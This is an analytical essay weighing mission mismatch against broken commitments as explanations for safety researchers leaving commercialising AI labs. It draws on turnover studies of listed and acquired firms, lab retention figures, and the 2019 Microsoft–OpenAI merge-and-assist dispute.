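# Mission mismatch as an innocent explanation for safety staff leaving commercializing AI labs

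## Two explanations for the same resignation

Mission mismatch is a gap between the purpose an organisation hired someone for and the purpose it pursues now. It can lead people to leave even when no one has done wrong. Two of the companies that build the most capable AI systems recruited many of their first staff for something other than selling software. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI researchers, began with a focus on making AI safe and now sells the Claude models. Both employ safety staff, who work to study or reduce the risks of AI systems and include policy and preparedness staff. Since 2020 a good number of them have left, and some have complained in public. Critics take the departures as a sign that the labs broke their word. Another possibility is that a lab that hires people to do research and then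 turns to products will lose some of them even if it keeps every promise it made.

Daniel Kokotajlo's resignation fits either explanation. Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher and quit in April 2024, writing that he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system that can do any cognitive task a person can). He told Fortune (2024) that he had worried about a changing culture since before November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. He also said that the company was marginalizing people who worked mainly on AGI safety. He may have expected a research lab with unusual scruples and found himself in a technology company, or the company may have told him and his colleagues things that turned out to be false. Either could have caused his loss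 of confidence, which he did not tie to any particular promise.

Part of the confusion comes from not distinguishing what a lab led people to believe from what it promised them. A hiring premise is whatever a lab led a recruit to believe about its purpose, structure or resources, whether or not anyone promised it. When the premise stops being true, the recruit has a mission mismatch. A broken commitment is a specific promise to staff or the public that the lab did not keep while the promise still stood. If the lab openly withdraws or weakens the promise first, that is a revised commitment. People who relied on the promise may be just as angry about the change, but they cannot accuse the lab of hiding it.

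### OpenAI's turn to products

Mismatch needs a change of purpose. At OpenAI the turn to products, the period in which a lab's main activity shifts from research to selling AI systems, came in steps:

- 2015: the founders set up OpenAI as a nonprofit with the stated aim, as Fortune (2023) recalled, of spreading the benefits of advanced AI widely.
- 2019: OpenAI creates a "capped-profit" arm, which can take investors' money and pay them a limited return, and Microsoft invests.
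- 2020: OpenAI starts selling access to its models through an API, an interface that lets other companies build the models into their own software.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- October 2025: OpenAI recapitalises as a for-profit company. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, keeps a stake of 26 per cent, according to the New Yorker passages that the newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI #16*, reproduces.

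Because the lab commercialized in steps, it is hard to say who joined late, meaning after it was already selling products. Mismatch explains a late joiner's exit less well, because they could see what they were joining. If commercialization began with the API, Kokotajlo joined about two years after it started. If it began with ChatGPT, he joined the year it happened, and a consumer business with many competing priorities grew up around him afterwards. The choice of date can therefore change how well mismatch explains a departure.

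### Why people sort by purpose

The usual explanation of why people leave when an organisation's purpose changes comes from the organisational psychologist Benjamin Schneider, who argued in 1987 that the people in an organisation largely determine how it behaves. *The People Make the Place Complicated* (Jackson and Chung, 2008) describes his attraction-selection-attrition model. People are drawn to organisations full of others like themselves, and the organisations select applicants who resemble their current staff. Misfits who are hired anyway tend to leave. Over the years, the staff grow more alike.

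That cycle doesn't require the organisation to change, but suppose it does. A lab that advertises open-ended safety research attracts people who want to do it, some of them for less money than they could earn elsewhere. Once the lab has customers, different people apply, and managers select for different skills. The researchers who were once typical of the lab no longer fit in, even though they still want what they wanted when they joined. This can happen without anyone having deceived them.

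It is less certain how strongly purpose sorts people. Around 1990 Jennifer Chatman and her colleagues tested a related idea, person-organisation fit, and found that the match between a person's values and those of the organisation predicted satisfaction, commitment and turnover. Other tests found weaker effects. In *Do People Make the Place?*, subjects received job offers from two organisations and accepted the one they preferred. Among the needs measured, the two groups differed only in their need for achievement. That experiment tested only whom organisations attract, and it measured general psychological needs. Convictions about whether a technology might kill everyone could sort people much more strongly.

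Some people with a plain mismatch stay. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, described his own case in a thread he posted in the week after the board fired Altman. Achiam (2023) wrote that in 2019 he was a firm "No" whenever colleagues discussed commercialising AI, and that he had imagined a path of pure scientific research. In 2020 he told Altman, in front of other staff, that a planned release was a terrible idea. By 2023 he thought the releases had yielded an enormous amount of information about safety and had made the public aware of the subject. He disclosed that he had a financial stake in the company, which is a reason to discount his account somewhat. Still, his case suggests that mismatch should make early staff more likely to leave without driving all of them out, and that some of those who stay will have changed their minds rather than merely tolerated commercialisation.

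### Reneging and incongruence

People also leave because they think their employer broke its word. Psychologists study this through the "psychological contract", a person's beliefs about what they and their employer owe each other. Morrison and Robinson (1997), in *When employees feel betrayed*, modelled how an employee gets from such a belief to anger and a sense of betrayal. *Antecedents of Psychological Contract Breach* (Vantilborgh, Bidee and colleagues, 2016) explains the model's two routes to the conclusion that an employer has failed to deliver. One is reneging, where the employer recognises the obligation but can't or won't meet it. The other is incongruence, where the two sides understood the obligation differently. Reneging on a specific, standing promise is a broken commitment, while incongruence is much closer to mission mismatch, although the person who resigns over it may feel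 just as betrayed.

So a sincere feeling of betrayal is weaker evidence than it sounds. The W. P. Carey School of Business' *Promises, promises* (2011) describes psychological contracts as at work whenever employees form expectations of how an employer will treat them, and its examples are as ordinary as professional courtesy and regular time off. *Psychological Contract Breach and Outcomes*, a 2022 review of reviews, notes that most definitions rest on promises the two sides exchanged when the relationship formed. An outsider who hears only the leaver's account cannot tell whether a promise or only an expectation lies underneath. Working conditions colour the judgement too. Vantilborgh and colleagues had volunteers in a Belgian youth organisation fill in short surveys on the days they volunteered, and then ran a weekly version that included paid employees. People with more resources for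 the work, such as a say in their own tasks, felt better and reported fewer breaches. A bad mood made people more likely to perceive a breach, but only in the short term. A safety team that is short of computers and influence would, on these results, be quicker to conclude that the lab had cheated it. (The shortage might, of course, be the very thing the lab had promised to prevent.)

Achiam's thread describes incongruence well. Altman, he wrote, understands people's positions and discusses them fluently, and listeners sometimes mistake that understanding for a commitment to act. In Achiam's experience, when Altman agrees in principle he means only that, and when he states a plan he carries it out. Ronan Farrow, who investigated Altman for The New Yorker with Andrew Marantz, saw the same trait and drew a harsher conclusion. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Farrow said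 that Altman very often wants whatever the person he is talking to wants at that moment, and that most of the people the two reporters interviewed had found they could not rely on what he told them. The two accounts are closer than they look. A manager who misleads people by accident is at worst vague. If he knows that staff habitually mistake his sympathy for a promise and lets them, he still has not reneged in Morrison and Robinson's sense, but he is not innocent either.

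Mismatch and a broken commitment can both explain one resignation. A researcher may dislike the turn to products and also hold a promise that the lab failed to keep, and may have gone looking for the promise because of the dislike. The premise on which researchers were hired may itself have been a promise. Altman told early recruits that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, according to the New Yorker account in thezvi, and some took pay cuts to join. If he said so in those terms, the later change of structure broke a promise as well as changing the atmosphere. If recruits inferred it from the legal form, they had little more than a reasonable expectation.

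### How much one observation is worth

A likelihood ratio measures how far an observation should shift opinion between two explanations. It is the probability of the observation if the first explanation holds, divided by its probability if the second does. Multiplying the starting odds by this ratio gives the updated odds, so a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. Since the two explanations overlap, the clearest comparison is between a lab that changed its purpose but kept its promises and a lab that changed its purpose and broke a promise.

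Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 in 100 safety researchers leave in the year after a lab turns to products if it has kept its promises, and 24 in 100 leave if it has also broken one. An unexplained resignation is then 1.2 times as likely if the lab has broken a promise. Someone who thought a broken promise 50 per cent likely before the resignation would now think it about 55 per cent likely, so the resignation is very weak evidence.

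Now suppose records show that the lab made a dated promise, delivered far less, and announced no change in between. Most broken promises leave no such records, so assume they turn up at 40 in 100 labs that broke a promise. At labs that kept theirs, they turn up in perhaps 2 cases in 100, through a misread document or a quarrel over accounting. The records are therefore 20 times as likely at a lab that broke a promise. Multiplying the first result by 20 gives odds of 24 to 1, or 96 per cent, that the lab broke its promise. Even a sceptic who started at 4 to 1 against would end at 6 to 1 in favour. OpenAI's 2023 pledge of a fifth of its computing power to one safety team is the commitment closest to this pattern.

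Multiplying the likelihood ratios is valid only when the observations are independent of each other once the explanation is fixed, and resignations rarely are. Ten independent exits at 1.2 each would give a combined ratio of about 6, but ten exits from one team may provide little more evidence than one, because colleagues often leave together after the same meeting, sometimes for the same start-up. Records of a shortfall are evidence about whether the lab broke its promise, but they don't show that a given person left because of it. Showing that requires knowing what the person said at the time and when they left.

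### What each explanation predicts

If mismatch is the whole story, one would expect the following:

- Early hires leave at a higher rate than late joiners, who knew that the lab sold products.
- Exits follow changes of strategy, such as a new product line or a new corporate structure, whether or not any promise fell due.
- Researchers outside safety leave too, because someone who came for open-ended science has the same grievance.
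- Leavers talk about direction and culture, and name no specific breach.
- Similar labs that broke no promise lose staff at similar rates.

A broken commitment should leave different traces:

- Somebody can produce the promise, with its wording and date, and measure how far the lab fell short.
- Late joiners leave as well, since the promise may be what drew them in.
- Colleagues with no stake in the leaver's quarrel give the same account, and documents or sworn testimony support it.
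- The lab reinterprets the promise afterwards, so that it turns out to have meant less than everyone thought.

Some evidence from ordinary workplaces suggests that newcomers will leave quickly over a broken promise. *Pathways through organizational socialization* followed new hires through their first months. Four who had otherwise been settling in well concluded that their employer had broken a promise that mattered to them, over supervision or annual leave. All four began looking for other jobs, and two left within the year. This is a very small group, and their disputes were quite different from a dispute about AGI. Joining date is also an imperfect test of mission mismatch, because a lab can recruit someone on a safety premise long after it has begun selling products, then change course again.

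When departing staff are expected to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a leaver's silence about specifics is only weak evidence that they had no specific complaint. Kokotajlo refused to sign one, though he then expected this to cost him his equity, which he put at about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. A colleague who did sign might have had the same complaint and kept it private. A lab's reinterpretation of its own words is also ambiguous, because incongruence would produce it too. The lab may honestly have meant less than the leaver understood. Reinterpretation is evidence against the lab mainly where the original wording rules out the narrower reading.

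The observations people cite most favour neither explanation. Kokotajlo told Fortune that OpenAI had once had about 30 people working on AGI safety and was down to about 16 by August 2024, and he described them as "individually giving up". That is a steep fall, but we can't infer much about the cause without knowing the attrition (the share of a group that leaves over a given period, for any reason) that a comparable lab would have had if it had kept its promises. Mentions of "the mission" don't settle the question either, since people who were disappointed and people who were deceived both use the word. Moving to a rival also fits both explanations. Someone who goes from OpenAI to Anthropic has joined another company that sells AI systems, so they can't have been objecting to commerce alone, but they might have left for a better fit or because they no longer believed their old employer.

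### Altman's account and the leavers'

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has offered something close to the mismatch explanation himself. His remark comes from a New Yorker article by Farrow and Marantz, which Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) dates to 6 April of that year. In thezvi's extract and in Tech Brew, Altman says his "vibes don't match" a lot of the traditional AI-safety stuff. The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* has the trivially different wording "don't really fit with", but it presents the remark as Altman's explanation of why so many safety researchers have left. In the passage thezvi reproduces, he is discussing whether OpenAI still gives safety priority. He insisted that it did and, when the reporters pressed him for specifics, said the company would still run "safety projects, or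 at least safety-adjacent projects". He was conceding that his outlook differs from that of the people his company had hired to work on safety. That difference could plausibly explain why they left, but he doesn't say so in that passage.

He has also defended changing course, telling The New Yorker that some people want a leader who is sure of what he thinks and sticks to it, but that the field moves too fast for that. Thezvi quotes a defence of the company's record by an OpenAI researcher who posts as roon. Roon says that the alignment team, which works on making AI systems do what people intend, still exists and is among OpenAI's largest and best-supplied research programmes, and that when a named team dissolves, the cause usually has more to do with people than with the team's function. Thezvi accepts that the work is real but considers most of it too close to present-day products to count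 as preparation for far more capable systems. This disagreement is itself a mismatch, and it could persist between two people who agreed on exactly what OpenAI had promised.

The two sides had talked past each other in much the same way in May 2024. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team with co-founder Ilya Sutskever, resigned and told the remaining staff that he was counting on them to "ship" a cultural change (Fortune, 2024). Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, replied that they would delay a release if the model had not met their safety bar (Axios, *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*, 2024). Talk of culture and good intentions fits the mismatch explanation. But OpenAI had also made its computing pledge to Leike's team, and whether it kept that pledge can be checked.

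Other people who left cite a lack of trust. Kokotajlo said the board crisis "sealed the deal" for him because Altman and Brockman seemed to be gathering power, though he admitted he couldn't see what went on behind the scenes. Sutskever compiled memos on Altman's conduct, as did Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic. Semafor quotes The New Yorker's summary of the material as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". The reporters say it contains no single decisive item, which makes it hard to weigh. Many small incidents reported by several witnesses can add up to strong evidence, but only if the witnesses formed their views independently, and senior colleagues at one company seldom do.

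Much of the disagreement is about when Altman's views diverged from those of his safety staff. If he shared their fears in 2015 and later stopped, those who left experienced a mismatch, however painful. If he never shared those fears, he hired them on a premise that was false from the start. Marantz told WNYC Studios that, by many people's account, Altman had to persuade frightened researchers that he was as scared as they were, which Marantz called a good recruiting pitch. On the other side, Altman wrote on his public blog in 2015 that a superhuman machine might kill everyone merely because it did not care about people, which is at least some evidence that he told the public what he told recruits.

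## How many researchers leave when a firm goes public or is bought

To judge whether a lab lost unusually many people, we need to know how many a firm usually loses when its purpose changes and no safety promise is at stake. Economists have measured something close to this in ordinary technology companies when they hold an initial public offering (IPO), first selling shares on the stock market, or when a bigger company buys them. Either event can quickly change a firm's purpose, leaving people working for a different kind of organisation from the one they joined.

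### Firms that listed and firms that nearly did

Shai Bernstein's *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015) studies how going public changes a firm's research by comparing firms that filed and went public with firms that filed and then withdrew. Comparing the same firm before and after would mislead, because firms tend to go public after a breakthrough, and their research would probably look duller afterwards anyway. The sample was 1,488 firms that went public and 323 that withdrew between 1985 and 2003, all of which held patents (Bernstein, 2011, a longer draft of the paper).

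The firms that withdraw may still be the weaker ones. Bernstein addressed this problem by using changes in the NASDAQ, a stock index heavy in technology companies. A firm that happens to file just before the market falls is more likely to withdraw, but a two-month dip has little to do with how good that firm's research will be over the next five years.

The draft explains the logic with three kinds of firm. The numbers here are invented, and each kind is equally common. Strong firms would produce research worth 3 if they stayed private, and they list whatever the market does. Middling firms would produce 2, and they list only if the market rises. Weak firms would produce 1 and never list. In this example, listing lowers a firm's research by 1, and the market is as likely to rise as to fall. The firms that list average 1.67 and the firms that withdraw average 1.33, so listing appears to help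 research even though it harms it. Firms that filed before a rise average 1.33, while those that filed before a fall average 1.67, so a rising market lowers average research by a third of a point. It also raises the share of firms that list from one in three to two in three. Dividing the drop in research by the increase in that share gives a loss of 1 for each firm whose decision the market changed, which is the true effect.

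The real data show the same pattern. In the draft, a plain comparison of the two groups shows no difference in the quality of later patents, while the comparison based on market movements shows a large fall. Bernstein also checked market movements after each firm's decision, when they should no longer matter, and found that they did not predict its later research.

The published article found a 40 per cent fall in how often later patents cited the firm's own (the draft had said 50). The firms produced as many patents as before, but their research became more conventional and their best inventors became more likely to leave. Andrews (2013), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that inventors were about 18 per cent more likely to leave if their firm had listed, but gives no base rate, so the figure can't be turned into a headcount. The firms also hired many new inventors and produced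 more spin-off companies, which suggests that some inventors left to do work they could no longer do there.

Inventors may also leave after a listing because it has made them rich enough to quit. If money explained all the departures, the study would tell us little about mission mismatch. Bernstein found one piece of evidence against this. Where the chief executive also chaired the board, and so had less to fear from impatient shareholders, research quality fell less and fewer inventors left. It is hard to see why the inventors' wealth would depend on who chaired the board. Bernstein couldn't rule out the effect of money on inventors, but at least some of the departures seem to follow from what managers wanted the research to be.

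Babina, Ouimet and Zarutskie found the same pattern in US Census data, concluding in *Going Entrepreneurial?* (2017) that going public itself leads employees to leave for startups. In a related paper, Babina and colleagues found the effect among high-wage employees, although going public had no significant effect on the earnings growth of people already at the firm.

### Startups that somebody bought

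A startup's ordinary employees have no say in whether it is sold, so an acquisition gives them an employer they did not choose. The management scholar J. Daniel Kim treated this as close to an experiment. In *Predictable Exodus* (2019), Kim used US Census records to follow about 230,000 employees of 3,700 high-tech startups that other firms bought between 1990 and 2011. Kim tried to match each one with a person of similar earnings, age and gender whom the same buyer had hired in the usual way that year. Kim excluded founders and the very first employees, who may have had a say in the sale, and anyone who stayed less than two quarters at the buyer, because the buyer may have declined to keep them.

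In the first year, 34 per cent of the acquired employees left, compared with 12 per cent of similar ordinary hires. On a team of 30, that would mean losing about ten people instead of three or four. The gap then narrowed, which would make sense if the people who fitted worst left first. Kim's example is Dialpad, an internet-calling startup that Yahoo bought in 2005. Almost all of its 40 employees moved to Yahoo, but they complained of bureaucracy, and over 70 per cent had left within three years despite incentives to stay.

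Kim could also predict which startups' employees were more likely to leave. For each startup, he calculated what share of the people who quit before the sale had moved to another young company. A high share suggested that the startup attracted people who liked startups. Employees of startups in the top quarter on this measure were about 12 percentage points more likely to leave within three years than employees of those in the bottom quarter. The difference appeared only where the buyer was less startup-minded than the firm it bought.

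Kim (2020), in *Organizational Mismatch*, then ran the same test on the ordinary hires, some of whom had also come from a more startup-minded employer. For them the mismatch made almost no difference. Kim's explanation is that they had considered the new employer's character when they chose it. This is the best evidence available for treating late joiners differently from early ones. A researcher who joined OpenAI after it had started selling access to its models is more like Kim's ordinary hires than like the staff of an acquired startup, at least if the company was frank about what it had become.

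Kim also found that top earners, who are normally less likely to leave than their colleagues, became more likely to leave after an acquisition, but only from the second year on. Kim suspects that they were waiting for their shares to vest, or become theirs to keep. If so, a resignation can come long after the event that caused it, and one that closely follows a new controversy may have more to do with a vesting schedule.

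The records don't distinguish people who quit from people the buyer fired, but acquired workers who left were about as likely to find work as other leavers, which suggests that mass dismissals don't explain the result. The records also lack job titles, so the 34 per cent covers everyone from engineers to accountants. The published version, *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy* (Kim, 2024), confirmed the higher turnover and found a smaller gap where the founders stayed, where people had worked at the startup for longer, and where the buyer kept the startup as a separate unit.

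### What scientists pay for freedom

A change of purpose may push out a researcher whose salary has not changed if it takes away freedom the researcher values. *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 2004), which predates both of these studies, looked at firms that let their researchers pursue and publish work of their own. If scientists enjoy that freedom, they should accept lower pay to get it. But a firm may allow it because it gains something, such as earlier access to new discoveries, and then it could afford to pay more.

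Stern collected the job offers that postdoctoral biologists had received and compared the different offers made to the same person. The offers with more scientific freedom paid less, even when Stern looked only at offers from employers other than universities. The result depended on comparing offers to the same person. The most able scientists tend to get offers with both more money and more freedom, so comparing salaries across scientists can't show whether they give up pay for freedom.

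Research freedom is therefore part of a researcher's compensation. Suppose, with invented figures, that a researcher turns down a $300,000 salary for $250,000 at a lab where she can choose her own problems. If the lab later assigns her to a product at the same salary, she has lost something she valued at $50,000 a year or more, even though nobody lied to her. Stern studied which jobs people take, so extending his finding to why they leave is an inference, though a short one. The finding applies most directly to safety staff who took less money for the sake of the mission, as some of OpenAI's early recruits did. A lab can make up for lost freedom with a raise, but it is less obvious what raise would satisfy someone who took the job to prevent a catastrophe and now thinks the lab is making one more likely.

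### Retention at the AI labs

The most quoted retention figures for the labs themselves come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that publishes a yearly report on technology hiring from its own database of over 650 million professionals. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* describes the figure as the share of people each company hired between 2021 and early 2023 who were still there two years later. Fortune (2025) described the people counted more loosely, as those hired over the last two years. SignalFire invests in technology companies and its reports advertise the database, which is a reason to be somewhat cautious about the headline rankings but not to dismiss the data.

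In August, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported newer figures from Zeki Data, a British data company. Zeki used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten companies, and counted how many arrived for each one who left.

| Company | SignalFire 2025: still there after two years | Yearly rate of leaving this implies | Zeki 2026: arrivals per departure |
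|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | about 11% | 22 (in 2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 12% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | about 18% | 5.7 (in 2025) |
| Meta | 64% | about 20% | 3 (in 2025) |

The third column is based on the assumption that people left at a steady rate over the two years. On that assumption, Anthropic and DeepMind lost people about as fast as the buyers in Kim's study lost their ordinary hires in the first year, and OpenAI lost people about one and a half times as fast. None of the four came close to 34 per cent.

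Zeki's ratios need more care, because a company that is hiring quickly will have a high ratio even if many people are leaving. Growth rates allow a rough correction. According to Nolan, research and engineering headcount has grown by about 97 per cent a year at OpenAI and 152 per cent at Anthropic. If both grew at that pace in 2025, the ratios imply that OpenAI lost about 21 per cent of the researchers and engineers it had at the start of the year, and Anthropic about 7 per cent. Slower growth would lower both estimates. The estimates are close enough to SignalFire's to suggest that the gap between the two labs is real.

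The cause of the gap is uncertain. Anthropic also turned to selling products when it put Claude on sale in 2023, yet far fewer of its staff from the same years left. If selling AI were enough to drive people out, the two labs should have lost staff at more similar rates. A broken promise at OpenAI would explain the difference. But Anthropic was also younger and a more fashionable place to work, as SignalFire's researchers noted when they found that engineers were eight times more likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic than the other way.

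Rankings like these can also reverse when the measure changes. In May 2025 Meta had the worst retention of the four. In August SignalFire published figures showing that two engineers joined Meta for each one who left, which Semafor reported as *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025). Semafor added that OpenAI and Anthropic had histories too short for a fair assessment. SignalFire (2026) gives no retention figures by lab. The closest figures it gives are for twelve large technology companies, where about 9 per cent of engineers leave, compared with about 13 per cent of sales and design staff. It also found that the AI labs now employ sales, marketing and design staff in much the same proportions as those companies.

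DeepMind is the clearest case of a research lab whose purpose changed after staff had joined. In the second quarter of 2023 it hired about twelve researchers and engineers for each one it lost; by the third quarter of 2026 it was hiring two. Over that period Google organised the lab more tightly around its Gemini models and restricted publishing, with a six-month embargo on some papers. Those restrictions are close to the loss of freedom that Stern's biologists would have paid to avoid. A former DeepMind engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 "thought they were joining an AI research lab" and then had to build products for Google. The paper on AlphaFold2, the lab's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, has 29 named authors, 13 of whom have left.

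Even here, mismatch is only part of the explanation. Current and former staff also mentioned large cash offers from rivals, poor morale and the lure of stock in companies that had yet to list. A quarter of those who left in the past year went to Anthropic and 14 per cent to OpenAI, both of which sell products. Zeki found that DeepMind was losing ground in language models, whose specialists made up 19.2 per cent of leavers and 15.6 per cent of joiners, and gaining in machine learning for science. One would expect the opposite if the turn to Gemini were driving out the scientists. Rivals pay most for people who can build language models, so money probably explains much of this pattern.

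None of these counts separates safety staff from other employees. A lab could keep 80 per cent of its employees but lose most of a small safety team, and the table would not show the loss.

### How far the comparison carries

The firms in Bernstein's and Kim's studies had not promised their staff that they would put humanity's interests ahead of shareholders'. The departures from those firms therefore show how many people can leave over a change of purpose when no such promise exists. They can't show that any particular lab behaved well, because a lab that broke its word would lose people too.

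The innocent effect at an AI lab may be smaller than Kim's 34 per cent, for two reasons. First, an acquisition happens in a day, whereas OpenAI commercialised over several years, so people who disliked the direction could leave gradually or decline to join. Second, not all of the 34 per cent is innocent, because some of Kim's buyers must have broken promises of their own, such as keeping a product alive or leaving a team alone, and the Census has no record of those.

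Other considerations push the other way. AI researchers can find another job more easily than almost anyone, and Kim's top earners, who presumably had the best alternatives, were the ones whom acquisitions did most to drive out. Safety staff often hold strong convictions about what their employer should be doing. Someone who dislikes meetings may put up with them for the money, but someone who thinks the product is dangerous has less reason to stay. I doubt that

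 anyone can say which set of reasons is the stronger without figures for safety teams at several labs.

The studies change how much a wave of departures counts as evidence. Suppose someone learns only that a third of a safety team left in the year after a lab turned to products. That would be surprising at a lab where nothing had changed, since ordinary hires in Kim's study left at about a third of that rate. At a lab that changed its purpose but kept its promises, it would roughly match what happened at the acquired startups. Departures on this scale are therefore about as likely whether the lab kept its promises or broke them. Even a fall like the one Kokotajlo described at OpenAI, from about 30 AGI safety staff to 16, is not outside the range. Kim found that about 60 per cent of acquired employees left within three years at firms that bought startups repeatedly.

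### The people who stay

Departures also affect the colleagues left behind. By Andrews's account, Bernstein's study found that the patents of inventors who stayed at a newly listed firm fell in quality by 48 per cent. Some of that decline must come from managers steering them towards safer projects, but losing colleagues also does damage by itself. Kim cites research showing that when an inventor died early, an event unrelated to the firm's strategy, their collaborators' performance suffered for a long time afterwards. A safety team that loses the people who designed its methods probably suffers in a similar way.

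Bernstein (2012), in *IPOs and Innovation*, cautions that such departures may be good for society because they free inventors to start their next venture. The same could be true of safety researchers. One who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic or a nonprofit takes their expertise along, so the world still has as much of it. But the lab they left has less, and it is still releasing models.

Listed firms made up for some of their losses by hiring new inventors and buying other companies, and the patents they acquired this way came to almost a third of their portfolios within five years. A lab can also hire new safety researchers, including very good ones if it is rich. But if Schneider's attraction-selection-attrition model is right, the replacements will mostly be comfortable with selling AI. They may be excellent at improving the current product's behavior but less inclined to argue for delaying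 the next one. If the lab needs someone to make that argument, the loss is just as serious even when the earlier staff left because of an honest change of direction.

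## The Microsoft deal and the founders of Anthropic, 2019–2021

The first large group to leave OpenAI over its direction left at the end of 2020. It included Dario Amodei, the vice-president of research; his sister Daniela, who worked in safety and policy; Jack Clark, the policy director; and the researchers Chris Olah, Jared Kaplan and Tom Brown. They and several others started Anthropic in 2021. These six had all joined OpenAI before it sold anything and left about half a year after it launched its first commercial product, the API, so mission mismatch should explain their departures better than almost anyone else's.

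On 29 December 2020 OpenAI (2020) announced Amodei's departure in friendly terms. The company wrote that he and a handful of colleagues were planning a new project, which would "probably focus less on product development and more on research". Altman thanked him and looked forward to working with the new venture. Amodei had told colleagues that he was proud of what they had done together and that everyone shared the goal of safe AGI. In the same post OpenAI put research, product and partnerships under one executive, Mira Murati, and credited her leadership of the API launch. A reader in 2020 would have seen researchers leaving a company that was becoming more commercial.

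The founders' later interviews partly support the mission-mismatch explanation. According to NDTV, Amodei left because he had a different vision of how to develop AI and wanted to pursue it on his own principles. In Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025), Clark said the group spent half its time trying to convince other people of its views and the other half working. Amodei had led the GPT-3 project with 50 to 60 per cent of OpenAI's computing power, but he did not control when the company released models, how it deployed them or whom it hired and promoted. People in that position might well leave even if nobody had lied to them.

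But Amodei also gives a second reason for leaving, which is that he distrusted OpenAI's leaders. In June 2026 he asked why anyone would argue with a person when "you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them" (Business Today, 2026). A year earlier, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer and his OpenAI departure*, he said that he left because he no longer believed in the leaders' sincerity, not because of technical disagreements. People can differ over purpose for years and still trust each other, so the distrust needs its own explanation. The New Yorker's April 2026 investigation offered a possible one.

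### The merge-and-assist clause

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it was concerned that late-stage AGI development could become a race without time for safety precautions. It therefore made the unusual commitment to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Most people call this the merge-and-assist clause, although the charter never uses the word "merge".

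Investors have an obvious reason to dislike such a clause, since it could require the company to help a rival just as their investment was about to pay off. In 2019 Microsoft was preparing to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. By the New Yorker's account, which thezvi reproduces, Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands with preserving this clause at the top, and Altman agreed to it. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found a new provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with anyone. He confronted Altman, who denied it existed. Amodei then read it aloud and made another colleague confirm it to Altman. Altman told the reporters that he doesn't remember this. In Amodei's words, "eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed".

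If this is accurate, the broken commitment is narrower than that summary suggests. Altman would have broken his agreement with Amodei to keep the charter's clause intact, which was a specific promise to one member of staff. Amodei learned only by reading the contract that the company had undercut it. OpenAI did not break the clause itself in 2019, because no rival was close to AGI and the clause did not yet apply.

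Altman could argue that Microsoft's veto still left OpenAI able to keep its promise, though he has not done so in the published accounts. OpenAI had promised to stop competing and to assist, and a company can do both without a merger, by halting its own training runs and lending a rival its researchers and computers. On that view the veto removed only one way of honouring the clause, and Altman may have thought that he had done what Amodei asked. This would be incongruence, the honest misunderstanding in Morrison and Robinson's model. Such a misunderstanding is a little hard to believe, because the clause was the top item on a written list, which leaves less room for confusion than the sympathetic conversations that Achiam described. The veto also mattered in practice. Handing over staff, models and computers is difficult without some kind of legal combination, and an investor who can forbid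 the combination can bargain over everything else.

### What the contract could settle

This dispute is easier to check than most because it involves written contracts. *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), by Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, confirms much of the background. Microsoft and OpenAI signed two agreements in July 2019, one on joint development and commercialisation and one setting up a limited partnership. The agreements made Microsoft solely responsible for commercialising new technology from the partnership. They also gave it the right to appoint a director to the nonprofit's board, but Microsoft never used that right, and it lapsed in 2023. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had been able to materially influence OpenAI's policy since 2019. Microsoft acknowledged this, although OpenAI had at first told the CMA that Microsoft had no such influence.

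The published decision does not show whether Microsoft had a merger veto, because the CMA removed details of some of Microsoft's rights at the companies' request. It describes Microsoft's formal governance rights under the later agreements as mostly the typical protections of a financial investor, which commonly include a say over mergers. If Microsoft's lawyers added the veto routinely, Altman may not have known it was there, and his denial would have been careless rather than dishonest. A deliberate lie also seems unlikely because the person he was speaking to had the document.

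One of the 2019 contracts has since become public. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (techyes, 2026) reports that a 36-page agreement with Microsoft was an exhibit in the trial of OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and the company. The agreement defines AGI in almost exactly the charter's words. According to the CMA, the partnership also excludes AGI from Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology. OpenAI's negotiators therefore did carry part of the charter into the deal, which counts against Amodei's figure of eighty per cent. But one contract may not settle the matter, because a definition of AGI belongs most naturally in the development agreement and a right to block mergers in the partnership agreement.

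In his reply, Altman says he doesn't recall the confrontation, but he doesn't dispute that the provision existed. OpenAI could easily have denied the provision if it hadn't existed, so the veto was probably real. The evidence on whether Altman had promised to prevent it, and whether he knew about it when he denied it, still comes mainly from Amodei.

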